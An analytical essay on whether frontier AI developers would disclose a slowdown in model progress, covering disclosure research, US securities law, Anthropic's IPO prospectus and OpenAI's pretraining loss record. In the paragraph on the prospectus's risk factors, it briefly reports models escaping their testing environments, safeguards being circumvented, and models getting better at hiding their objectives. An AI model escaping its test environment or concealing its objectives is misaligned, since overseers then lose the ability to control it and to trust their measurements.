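A regular schedule makes silence more suspicious, because a company that has already published a forecast can't easily claim to have none when the next update is due. About half the updates kept the range as wide as in the previous forecast, and around half of those also kept the same midpoint, so managers were often reporting no change. Candid managers may have chosen to update regularly, in which case the schedule would reflect their candour rather than produce it.

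A developer could do something similar by publishing a quarterly forecast of its next model's ECI score. An unchanged forecast would then be informative, and a missing one more so.

### Pay, careers and reputation

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, asked managers why they disclose information voluntarily and why they manage reported earnings. Their answers suggested that the share price motivates both, with only modest support for theories based on debt, bonuses or politics.

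How soon managers can sell their shares may therefore affect when they release bad news. Cheng and colleagues tested this on 7,536 company-years from 2006 to 2010 in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small American companies. They measured pay duration, the average time before a chief executive fully owns each part of a year's pay, weighted by value. For example, an executive might receive $1 million in salary, $1 million in share options that vest after four years, and $2 million in shares that vest after three. Salary counts as zero years, so the pay duration is (0 + 4 + 6) ÷ 4, or two and a half years.

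Companies whose managers' pay took longer to vest were more likely to issue bad-news forecasts the following year. The effect was stronger where boards were less independent and fewer analysts followed the company, so vesting seems to matter most where other checks on managers are weak. Companies that value openness might also choose longer vesting, which would produce the same pattern. But the result held when the economists used vesting times predicted from state and industry averages, which a company's own disclosure habits should hardly affect. The amount of share-based pay made no significant difference to how often managers issued forecasts once vesting time was taken into account.

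Outsiders might need about seven months to notice a plateau at a frontier developer. An executive whose shares vest in two and a half years would gain little personally by hiding the plateau until then, because the share price would have adjusted before the shares vested. An executive who could sell within the seven months would gain much more. A developer that planned to raise money in that time would also have a reason to delay disclosure, whatever its executives' pay.

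Managers sometimes benefit from a low share price. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which managers released bad news early, just before receiving share options, which are worth more when the price is low on the day of the award. They also cite a study in which managers issued more bad-news forecasts before buying their companies' shares. Both findings suggest that managers have considerable control over when bad news comes out.

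Chief executives also delay bad news because they fear dismissal. If they wait, good news might arrive to offset the bad, and then nobody need hear about it. In a study described in University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news*, Baginski, Campbell, Hinson and Koo found that chief executives stopped delaying if their contracts promised them enough money on dismissal. The payment had to be in the top half of those on offer, about $8 million or nine times a typical chief executive's salary. Terry College of Business' *The softer side of severance pay* reports that the effect was stronger for younger executives, who have less established reputations. However, *Does Ex Ante Severance Pay Affect the Timeliness of Bad News Disclosure?* found that severance pay did less to speed up disclosure when executives would lose more, financially or otherwise, by leaving. A founder who has spent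 a decade building an AI company may be in that position.

Baginski and colleagues found that managers still delayed bad news after 2000, when the American regulator began to require companies to give important news to all investors at the same time. Other researchers had thought the rule ended the delay, but they had not allowed for changes in how managers issued forecasts. Managers were giving a range of earnings more often and a single figure less often, and issuing more forecasts alongside quarterly results.

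Researchers writing for the French business school emlyon found that highly able managers were slower to report bad news and that providers of capital tended to overlook the delay, perhaps because such managers are hard to replace. If AI investors are as forgiving of well-known founders, the threat of losing investors' trust would do little to make those founders admit a plateau sooner.

### From poor earnings to a failed training run

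Companies must report earnings on a known date. *Voluntary Disclosure Incentives and Earnings Informativeness* argues that much of the value of regular reports comes from limiting how long managers can withhold bad news. It found that investors learned relatively more from earnings reports, compared with other sources, in bad quarters than in good ones. No such report exists for AI capabilities. A manager can hide poor earnings for a few weeks or months, but a developer that cancels a disappointing model may never have to disclose it. The 17% estimated for earnings forecasts is therefore more likely to be too low for developers than too high.

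A failed drug trial is a closer match to a failed training run. Both cost a great deal, take months and end in a result that a small group sees first. But drug companies usually name the drug and the outcome they are testing in a public register before they start, so outsiders know that a result is due and what would count as failure. An AI developer doesn't have to announce a run or the training loss it expects to reach. A drug trial's failure is also easier to recognize, because reinforcement learning may make up for a weak pretraining run.

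A plateau is also harder to recognise than a poor quarter, even for insiders. By the last weeks of a quarter, managers have a good idea of what earnings will be, and accounting rules settle most of the doubtful cases. Researchers who see two weak training runs could reasonably ask for a third. If that run took four months, the developer would have been silent throughout without anyone deciding to conceal anything, and outsiders could not tell this from deliberate delay.

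If a plateau affected every developer, one developer's admission could reveal it for all of them, so each one's decision to disclose would also depend on what the others did. According to Outlook Business' *Mum is the word*, Rogers, Schrand and Zechman examined 735 combinations of industry and year in other industries and found between 11 and 18 in which companies appeared to have kept quiet together about bad news that affected them all. That is about 2% of the total, but most industries in most years have no shared bad news to hide, so the proportion among those that did must be higher. Two years later, the industries where companies appeared to have kept quiet had lower sales growth and larger write-offs. Silence was more likely where managers held a lot of shares and expected their competitors to cooperate. Frontier developers are few and watch each other closely, which would make cooperation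 easier, though each could also win customers by showing that it was still improving.

Whether managers disclose a plateau could depend as much on how badly it hurts the company as on how clearly they see it. Desai and Schaupp found that companies in financial distress issued fewer forecasts as their condition worsened, while among other companies, weaker finances went with more forecasts (summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of Disclosing News in Distressed Organizations*). Managers of a failing company may expect to lose their jobs before anyone can punish them for staying silent, and an early warning could drive away suppliers and lenders they still need. If developers behaved similarly, one with other profitable businesses might admit to a slowdown fairly readily, but one that needed new investment to survive might say less as the slowdown got worse.

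## What securities law requires a developer to disclose

American securities law does not generally require a company to announce bad news immediately. Companies may not lie or tell misleading half-truths, and those that sell shares to the public must describe known problems at set times. Between those times, a developer could lawfully keep quiet about a disappointing model, as long as it was not selling shares and its executives said nothing misleading.

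### Silence, lies and half-truths

The main anti-fraud provision is Rule 10b-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942. It forbids making an untrue statement of a material fact, or omitting a material fact needed to keep a statement from being misleading, in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. An investor who sues must also show scienter, meaning that the speaker intended to deceive or was seriously reckless, and must have relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

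In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits half-truths but not pure omissions. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil, and a coming international cap on sulphur in ships' fuel threatened demand for it. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public reports. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell by about 41%. Moab, an investment fund, argued that Macquarie had committed fraud simply by breaking an SEC requirement to disclose known trends. The court unanimously disagreed. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child who never mentions having eaten a whole cake, and a half-truth to one who admits only to having had dessert.

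In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied merger talks that were under way. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to continue, but noted that "no comment" is generally equivalent to silence. It also held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. Suppose managers think there is a 30% chance that a weak training run marks a real plateau, and that a plateau would halve the share price. The expected loss is 15% of the company's value, which would matter to most investors. A developer could not excuse a false denial by arguing that it was still unsure about the run.

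In a 2001 case against the drug company Abbott Laboratories, US Judge Easterbrook wrote, "We do not have a system of continuous disclosure." Abbott had filed its annual report days before it received a warning letter from the drug regulator, and the court held that it did not have to amend the report. The European Union has a stricter rule that requires listed companies to publish inside information as soon as possible, with some permitted delays.

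The requirement to prove scienter (an intent to deceive, or recklessness) protects executives who are out of touch with their own researchers. A chief executive who said progress was steady before learning of a slowdown would be wrong but would not have committed fraud. This gives executives some reason not to ask too many questions before an interview, though a court might regard deliberate ignorance as reckless.

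### Which sentences would create liability

Courts call vague optimism puffery and dismiss claims based on it, on the theory that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In a 2023 case against Upstart, which uses AI to judge borrowers, a federal judge in Ohio ruled that describing the company's model as "fairly magical" was puffery, but let investors sue over the statement that the model had a significant advantage over conventional credit scores.

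In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can be misleading if the speaker does not hold it, or if it omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. An executive who says she believes scaling is still working similarly implies that someone has looked at the latest training runs.

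A safe harbour that Congress created in 1995 protects a listed company from liability to private investors for a forecast if the company labels it as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. The safe harbour does not cover private companies or statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. In those cases, a company can still rely on an older doctrine developed by judges, under which specific warnings next to a forecast may stop it from being misleading.

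The table applies these rules to sentences an executive might use after learning of a clear slowdown.

| Sentence | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "We're excited about what's coming." | Puffery |
| "There is no wall." | Probably puffery on its own, riskier as an answer to a question about a particular training run |
| "We expect our next model to be our biggest advance yet." | A forecast, which the safe harbour may protect if the company is listed, but not in an IPO |
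| "We believe scaling is still working." | An opinion, misleading if the executive does not hold it or nobody has checked |
| "We see no slowing in our results." | A false statement of present fact, and fraud if the executive knew |
| "Our progress could slow in future." | A half-truth in some courts, because it has already slowed |
| "We don't discuss unreleased models." | The same as silence |

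Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall" in November 2024. An investor who sued over that post would first have to establish what "wall" meant, and a developer whose pretraining had stalled while reinforcement learning still produced gains could argue that it had not hit one. "We see no slowing" is legally riskier for a developer because it describes what the company has observed, and a court could compare it with internal test results. A local slowdown might still not make the statement false.

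The law therefore makes the least informative statements the safest. An executive who switches from "we see no slowing" to "we're excited" might have received bad news, or legal advice to be vaguer. Lawyers give the same advice to healthy companies that are about to go public, so a change of wording is better evidence of bad news when the company's legal position has not changed.

### Private, about to list, or listed

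A private developer that learns its next model is hardly better than its last one has no duty to tell the public. It must not deceive anyone who buys its shares, including staff and investors in a funding round, and large investors can insist on written assurances before they invest. In 2018, the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with raising more than $700 million through false claims about its technology. In 2025, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping app, with raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers were making by hand. Both cases concerned what the companies told investors, not a failure to inform the public. Investors suing a private company have to show that they personally relied on a statement, whereas courts usually presume reliance when shares trade in an efficient market.

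OpenAI is in this position. It had confidentially filed for an IPO by June 2026, but Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, reports that it is now expected to list next year.

A developer that is about to list must disclose much more. Its registration statement, Form S-1, must include its accounts, its main risks and any known trend that is reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable for any material misstatement in the document and for leaving out a material fact that the rules require. Investors do not have to prove scienter. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful, but directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly. The underwriters, of which Anthropic's IPO had 22, therefore have a reason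 to ask about the next model.

Section 11 covers only what was true when the registration statement took effect, so a bad result that arrived a week later would create no liability. It also doesn't compensate buyers for anything they paid above the offer price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and were trading at around $95 that afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. A buyer who paid $111.50 and still held the shares at $60 when suing could recover at most $23 a share. If a disappointing model took the price from $95 to $85, Section 11 would give buyers nothing, because the price would still be above $83. After insiders' older shares begin to trade, buyers may also struggle to prove, as the law requires, that their shares came from the IPO.

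Once listed, a developer must report known trends in its quarterly and annual filings. Under *Macquarie*, investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission from these filings, but the SEC can still act. The requirement concerns the company's finances rather than its models, so if sales kept rising, managers could reasonably decide that a weaker model was not yet a reportable trend. Companies must also file a report within days of certain major events, such as the departure of a chief executive, but a disappointing model is not one of them.

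The accounts would not reveal a failed training run either. Companies normally record research computing as an expense when they use it, whether or not the research succeeds, so cancelling a run would not lead to a write-off. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on computing for model research and development in the first half of 2026. Investors can't tell from that total how much produced a better model.

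Several frontier developers belong to listed companies with other large businesses. Google's parent has been listed since 2004, and SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, listed in June 2026. Managers of these companies could argue that a stalled model was immaterial compared with their income from rockets, satellites or advertising. Anthropic could not make that argument, because its revenue comes from its models.

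Anthropic may have some months after listing before it must report again. The SEC does not let a company go public on accounts more than about four and a half months old. Anthropic's June figures would have passed that limit about a week before it listed, so it would have had to add third-quarter figures. Its next compulsory report should then be the annual one, due at the end of March 2027. A disappointment on 1 December could therefore stay out of its filings for four months, though Anthropic would probably publish quarterly results and take analysts' questions before then. Four months is still less than the seven that outsiders might need to spot a plateau in the trend lines.

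A developer that wanted to sell more shares in the meantime would have to file a new registration statement or update its old one, and Section 11 would apply again. A developer with plenty of cash could wait. Parekh notes that Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

### What Anthropic's prospectus told investors

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1, but did not give the number of shares or the price. The rules allow the draft to stay confidential during the SEC's review. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish the S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October, after SEC staff had had its disclosures for nearly five months, and the public had 24 days to read them before the shares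 began trading.

Anthropic's prospectus runs to 335 pages, of which 94 describe risks. The risk section is 69,800 words long, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). Even so, *The hidden threat in Anthropic’s prospectus* (2026), a guest column in SiliconANGLE, argues that the prospectus's 88 risk factors omit an important one, the possibility that AI companies' average costs will rise as they grow.

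Anthropic's plans depend heavily on better models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", in which AI systems improve their successors, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it can't do this. The company has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing. With fixed bills that large, it would find it hard to argue that a lasting slowdown in model progress was immaterial, so its next filings would probably have to disclose one that threatened sales.

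The risk factors in Anthropic's filing differ in whether they tell a reader that a problem has already occurred. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the statement that safeguards against misuse "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", which tells a reader that this has already happened. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic also warned that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as they get better at hiding their objectives. From that phrase alone, a reader cannot tell whether the decline has begun. Anthropic did report some embarrassing events as having happened. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) notes that the company disclosed an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer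 protection regulator, and models that had escaped their testing environments.

It also wrote that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help people make dangerous weapons, and that future models were "expected to demonstrate" them too. A new model no better than the current one would fulfil this prediction, although the wording suggests progress.

Anthropic's warning about revenue can be checked against what outsiders later learned. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it expected growth to slow, possibly significantly. Revenue had risen nearly 150%, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second. By the time the company published the filing, the third quarter had ended and growth had fallen to 45%, but the line for third-quarter revenue was still blank. Someone with only the filing would have seen the same warning whether growth had collapsed,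 slowed or sped up.

Anthropic had already shown investors its third-quarter revenue, $16.8 billion, and the press had reported it. Some people accused Anthropic of hiding the quarter. Mowshowitz rejects this because 26 days was not long enough to prepare full accounts to the standard of an S-1, and he expected the figures in the next amendment. That seems right, and the rule on stale accounts would have required Anthropic to include them anyway. The rules require companies to disclose revenue on a schedule, but they have no similar requirement for model quality. Mowshowitz attributes part of the slower growth to a period when Anthropic's models were relatively weak in practice. Investors could see the effect on revenue but had to judge the cause for themselves.

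Courts disagree about whether it is misleading to warn that something could happen when it already has. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held in 2021 that investors could sue Google's parent for warning of possible privacy problems after it had found a serious one in its Google+ social network. It ruled similarly in 2023 on Facebook's warnings about misuse of users' data. The Supreme Court agreed to review the Facebook decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling. Another appeals court took the opposite view in a 2015 case against the restaurant company Yum! Brands, reasoning that risk factors are about the future and investors should not read them as reports on the present.

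A developer's warning that its models "may not improve as quickly as they have in the past" would give almost no information about a plateau. A careful lawyer would include it either way, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The western court's approach makes the warning a little more useful, because a company that kept it unchanged during a plateau would risk a lawsuit. A later edit, such as "have not improved as quickly as we expected", should therefore be some evidence of a plateau. Comparing each filing with the previous one for changes of tense could help detect one.

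### Whether the threat of lawsuits speeds up bad news

A developer that has misled investors, even innocently at first, has a financial reason to correct the record quickly. Suppose a false statement keeps its share price $10 too high and new investors buy five million shares a month. Those investors lose about $50 million if the truth comes out after one month and about $300 million if it comes out after six. This incentive exists only if the developer made a misleading statement, so a company that said nothing about its progress would not have it.

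Skinner's *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (1997) returned to the idea that early warnings reduce the cost of lawsuits. It found that these warnings were more common in quarters that led to lawsuits, because managers warned most when the news was worst and a suit was likely anyway. It also found some evidence that earlier disclosure was associated with smaller settlements.

*Does Disclosure Deter or Trigger Litigation?* (Field, Lowry and Shu, 2005) found no evidence that disclosure triggered litigation and some evidence that it deterred certain kinds. The analysis allowed for influence in both directions, because companies that expect to be sued may warn investors more, which would make warnings look as though they caused the suits.

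Being sued over disclosure seems to make companies disclose less. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) followed companies involved in 827 class actions that investors filed over disclosure between 1996 and 2005. Afterwards, the companies gave investors less information, even though the 1995 safe harbour protected their forecasts. The managers apparently concluded that it was safer not to make forecasts.

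The best evidence that the threat of lawsuits affects disclosure comes from changes in the law, which individual companies do not choose. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) used three legal events that changed the expected cost of lawsuits for some American companies and not others. Companies issued fewer earnings forecasts when the risk fell and more when it rose. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) found the reverse for suits that shareholders bring on a company's behalf against its managers. Companies disclosed more when states made these suits harder to bring.

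On balance, the threat of a class action probably does lead companies to disclose some bad news about earnings, partly because investors soon see from the official figures that managers must have known earlier. After a cancelled training run, investors would need a leak or a former employee to learn that they had a claim. The threat of lawsuits therefore does less to encourage disclosure of a plateau than the earnings studies suggest. The managers Rogers and Van Buskirk studied learned to volunteer less, and managers at AI developers would easily learn the same lesson.

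Most suits over AI progress have begun with a promise the public could check. In June 2024 Apple presented a more personal version of its assistant, Siri, and the following March it postponed the new features. Shareholders sued in June 2025, alleging that Apple had lacked a working prototype and had no reasonable basis for the schedule it had advertised. They had a case to bring because Apple had named the features and tied them to a new generation of phones. A company that had promised only "exciting progress in AI" would have been much harder to sue, however far behind it was.

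Courts can dismiss lawsuits over even fairly specific claims. Tesla shareholders sued over statements by Elon Musk and the company about its driver-assistance software, which they said was far less capable and less safe than advertised. In September 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the complaint, ruling that some statements were about future plans and that the shareholders had not shown that Musk knew others were false. An AI developer's executives would have the same defences, and fewer outsiders would have seen the product.

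### Laws on AI transparency

Unlike securities law's disclosure requirements, which mainly bind public companies, AI-specific laws also apply to private ones, but they are about danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer could call a stalled model a breakthrough without breaking that rule, as long as it told the truth about the model's dangers.

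California requires large developers to send its emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models the public has never seen. By default, these are due every three months. Someone who read several successive summaries might notice that dangerous capabilities had stopped growing. But the summaries are confidential, and officials would be reading them for signs of danger.

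New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Neither state requires a developer to report that progress has slowed. The whistleblower protections cover catastrophic risk and breaches of the law, so an employee who told a reporter about a disappointing training run could not count on them.

The European Union comes closest to asking developers how fast they expect to progress. Its AI Act requires them to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing a threshold of training computation, or of learning that it will, so officials may hear of a large run before it ends. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, asks developers to define levels of risk and to estimate when they expect to build a model that exceeds the highest level they have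 reached so far. A developer that postponed that date by a year would be telling regulators it expected slower progress, at least in dangerous capabilities such as hacking or help with biological weapons. Developers send the full framework containing these risk levels and estimates to the EU's AI Office but have to publish at most a summary, so officials could learn the new date without it becoming public.

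## What developers said when pretraining was reported to be slowing

OpenAI's loss record covers the years when its pretraining stalled and recovered, so outsiders can compare what its executives said at the time with what its researchers had measured. The stall was only a local slowdown, but few other cases show as much about what a frontier developer knew and when.

### November 2024

On 9 November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a much smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Some staff thought it was no more reliable than its predecessor at certain tasks, such as coding. Four days later Bloomberg reported that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's hopes, that the next version of Google's Gemini was disappointing its developers, and that Anthropic's timetable for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped. Both outlets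 relied on anonymous sources.

None of the companies answered the specific claims. Google said it was pleased with Gemini's progress. OpenAI declined to comment, but within a day or so its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "there is no wall" without saying what he was replying to. A court would probably treat the post as puffery (see the discussion of securities law).

Anthropic also declined to comment, and pointed Bloomberg to a five-hour podcast interview with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, released two days earlier. Amodei argued that people had often predicted the end of scaling and that researchers had found a way past each obstacle, though he accepted that data might run out. He had probably recorded the interview before The Information's story appeared, in which case he was not responding to it. Amodei also said that Anthropic still planned to release Claude 3.5 Opus. It never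 did, and its next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, claimed in December 2024 that Claude 3.5 Opus had turned out well and that Anthropic was using it to improve a smaller, cheaper model. If so, the missing release was not a sign of failure, but outsiders could not check this.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until May 2024, made the plainest statement. He told Reuters the same week that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At a research conference in December, he predicted that pretraining as the field knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on. Sutskever knew OpenAI's methods well, but he had also founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose appeal to investors depended on the need for new ideas.

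Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in early December that progress would get harder in 2025 because the low-hanging fruit was gone. He was admitting some slowing, and Google had the largest income of any frontier developer from businesses other than AI.

### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had intended Orion to be GPT-5. The newspaper said the company had done at least two large training runs, each lasting months, and had run into new problems each time. In February 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5 and keep the name GPT-5 for a later system.

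When GPT-4.5 came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, pointed out that each half step in the company's version numbers had meant about ten times as much computing for pretraining. A full step would have meant about a hundred times as much. An outsider who knew this could have inferred from the name that GPT-4.5 was a smaller jump than GPT-4 because OpenAI had increased computing by less, and not necessarily because scaling had stopped working.

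OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, describing it as its largest and best model for chat. Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI wrote in the first version of the accompanying safety paper that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, but soon removed the sentence. API access cost $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and in April OpenAI told API users that it would end this access in July.

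This was a fairly candid account of one product, but OpenAI withheld GPT-4.5's loss, the figure its own researchers valued most. In April 2025 it published a conversation with the GPT-4.5 team. According to a later summary by Weights & Biases, which sells tools for tracking training runs, the team preferred loss and perplexity to scores on particular tasks. The team said it had aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, measured by effective compute, and believed it had succeeded. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this, because the company did not publish the loss for another 19 months.

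### OpenAI's admissions

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, attributed the model's improvement to better pretraining and post-training and wrote that there were no walls in sight. Two days later, The Information described an internal memo in which Altman had warned OpenAI's staff about Google's progress. It also reported that OpenAI was developing a model meant to fix problems in its pretraining.

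At the end of that month SemiAnalysis claimed that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. The phrase "widely deployed" excludes GPT-4.5, a completed full-scale run that OpenAI released and then largely withdrew.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, then confirmed part of the story. He said in a podcast in December 2025 that OpenAI had put so much into reasoning over two years that it had lost some of its strength in pretraining, and that he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had spent the previous six months rebuilding it. Chen presented the weakness as a side effect of a successful bet on reasoning, and as a problem OpenAI was already fixing.

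Pachocki did much the same when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to Tokenfeed, a news summary site, he told reporters that AI progress had been "surprisingly slow", then promised "pretty significant improvements in the short term" and "extremely significant" ones in the medium term. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the new model came from two years of research. Pachocki may have meant AI progress in general and not OpenAI's pretraining, but he described the slowness in the past tense while launching a better model.

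### What the loss figures show

Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining record on 22 November 2026. It gives the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. The record covers 13 public models or groups of models that share a base, and one internal model. The table shows ten of the 14 values, as listed by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) in *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案*. The last column converts each value to perplexity, on the usual assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

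| Date | Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 2.68 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 2.49 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | 2.44 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 2.43 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 2.33 |
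| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the public models, with a break in February 2026. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it. The Swedish site Techkoll (2026) reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet* that METR has since widened its estimate of the acceleration from sevenfold to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

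The earlier line understates how flat 2024 and 2025 were because it starts with the large step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.073 in the 12 months between those two models, but by only 0.025 in the next 33 months, up to GPT-5.2 in December. That is about 0.009 a year, an eighth of the earlier rate. In the 19 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, it fell by 0.016. It then fell by 0.040 in the four months before GPT-5.5, more than in the previous 33 months. This drop had already happened when Pachocki called progress surprisingly slow.

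GPT-4.5 is the exception in the flat years, since no later OpenAI model predicted the company's code better until February 2026. So greater scale was still lowering loss when The Information reported that Orion, the model released as GPT-4.5, was a disappointment. OpenAI still replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1, which predicted the code less well but was much cheaper to run.

It is harder to tell, even now, whether GPT-4.5 did worse than OpenAI forecast. That depends on the floor in the scaling law, L∞, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows its value for this code, as Aubard (2026) notes in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*. The estimates below use an exponent of 0.05, as in the earlier example. If the floor is 0.6, the fall in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is what a scaling law would predict from about 12 times as much computing, close to the tenfold increase the team said it had aimed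 for. If the floor is 0.3, the same fall corresponds to only about 3.5 times as much computing, and the run was a serious disappointment. OpenAI has published the loss, but not the amount of computing or the forecast.

There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the company did not correct for the change. This could hide some improvement between the two models, because loss is measured per token. If two models each have a total error of 270 units on the same file of code, but one tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens and the other into 270, the loss per token is 0.9 for the first model and 1.0 for the second. The change would not explain why loss barely moved between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 if those models use the same tokenizer.

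Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, partly because OpenAI measured loss only on code, which recent models have emphasized more in training. Ivanov tested this objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* by measuring the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material were strongly correlated, and the choice among them hardly changed the results. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, though Ivanov could not run the test on OpenAI's models. OpenAI also admits that its sample of code is small, so differences as slight as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 may be noise, but the steep fall in 2026 is much too large to be.

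### Why loss began to fall faster in 2026

How badly OpenAI misled anyone depends on why its loss was flat. gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter, argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem. The break in METR's chart coincides with a model code-named Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI had built up computing power over those two years that its pretraining runs used poorly, so after the fix it could scale up several times in quick succession. Outsiders estimate that a very large run takes three to four months, which leaves enough time for the models that followed. gw does not claim to have proved this, but treats it as the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

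In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026), an AI researcher who writes textbooks on language models, draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same chart. Raschka thinks that pretraining never reached a plateau and only became boring while researchers focused on RL. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training computing than GPT-4.5, which fits this reading. A company that stops making its runs bigger should not expect its loss to fall much further. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computing on the horizontal axis instead of dates. That would help settle the matter, because two runs with the same loss would show a failure of scaling if one had used ten times the computing of the other, but not if they were the same size.

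Chen's account combines parts of both explanations. In it, OpenAI neglected pretraining because RL was producing such good results, and the neglect did damage that took months to repair. If that is right, the company had no evidence that pretraining had reached its limit, and Altman had no general plateau to conceal. But OpenAI did have a problem of its own, which it did not mention publicly for at least several months.

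AI might also have sped up the research itself. Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-running research and investment in computing, and only part of it to automation. OpenAI's staff said that every idea they considered important in GPT-6 Astra's pretraining came from people. Some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, but only for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's loss was 0.783, so OpenAI had already made more than four-fifths of the gain between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra by then. AI may still have helped by writing code and running experiments, but it was probably not the main cause.

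Anthropic's record suggests that the years of flat loss were specific to OpenAI. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026, "responding in kind" to Pachocki. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, which may partly explain why Anthropic's later acceleration looks less sharp. The two companies measured loss on different text, so the levels are not comparable. The shapes of the curves still suggest that Amodei had better grounds than Altman for confidence in pretraining in November 2024, and that Bloomberg was wrong if it implied that all three companies had met the same obstacle.

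### How far "there is no wall" was true

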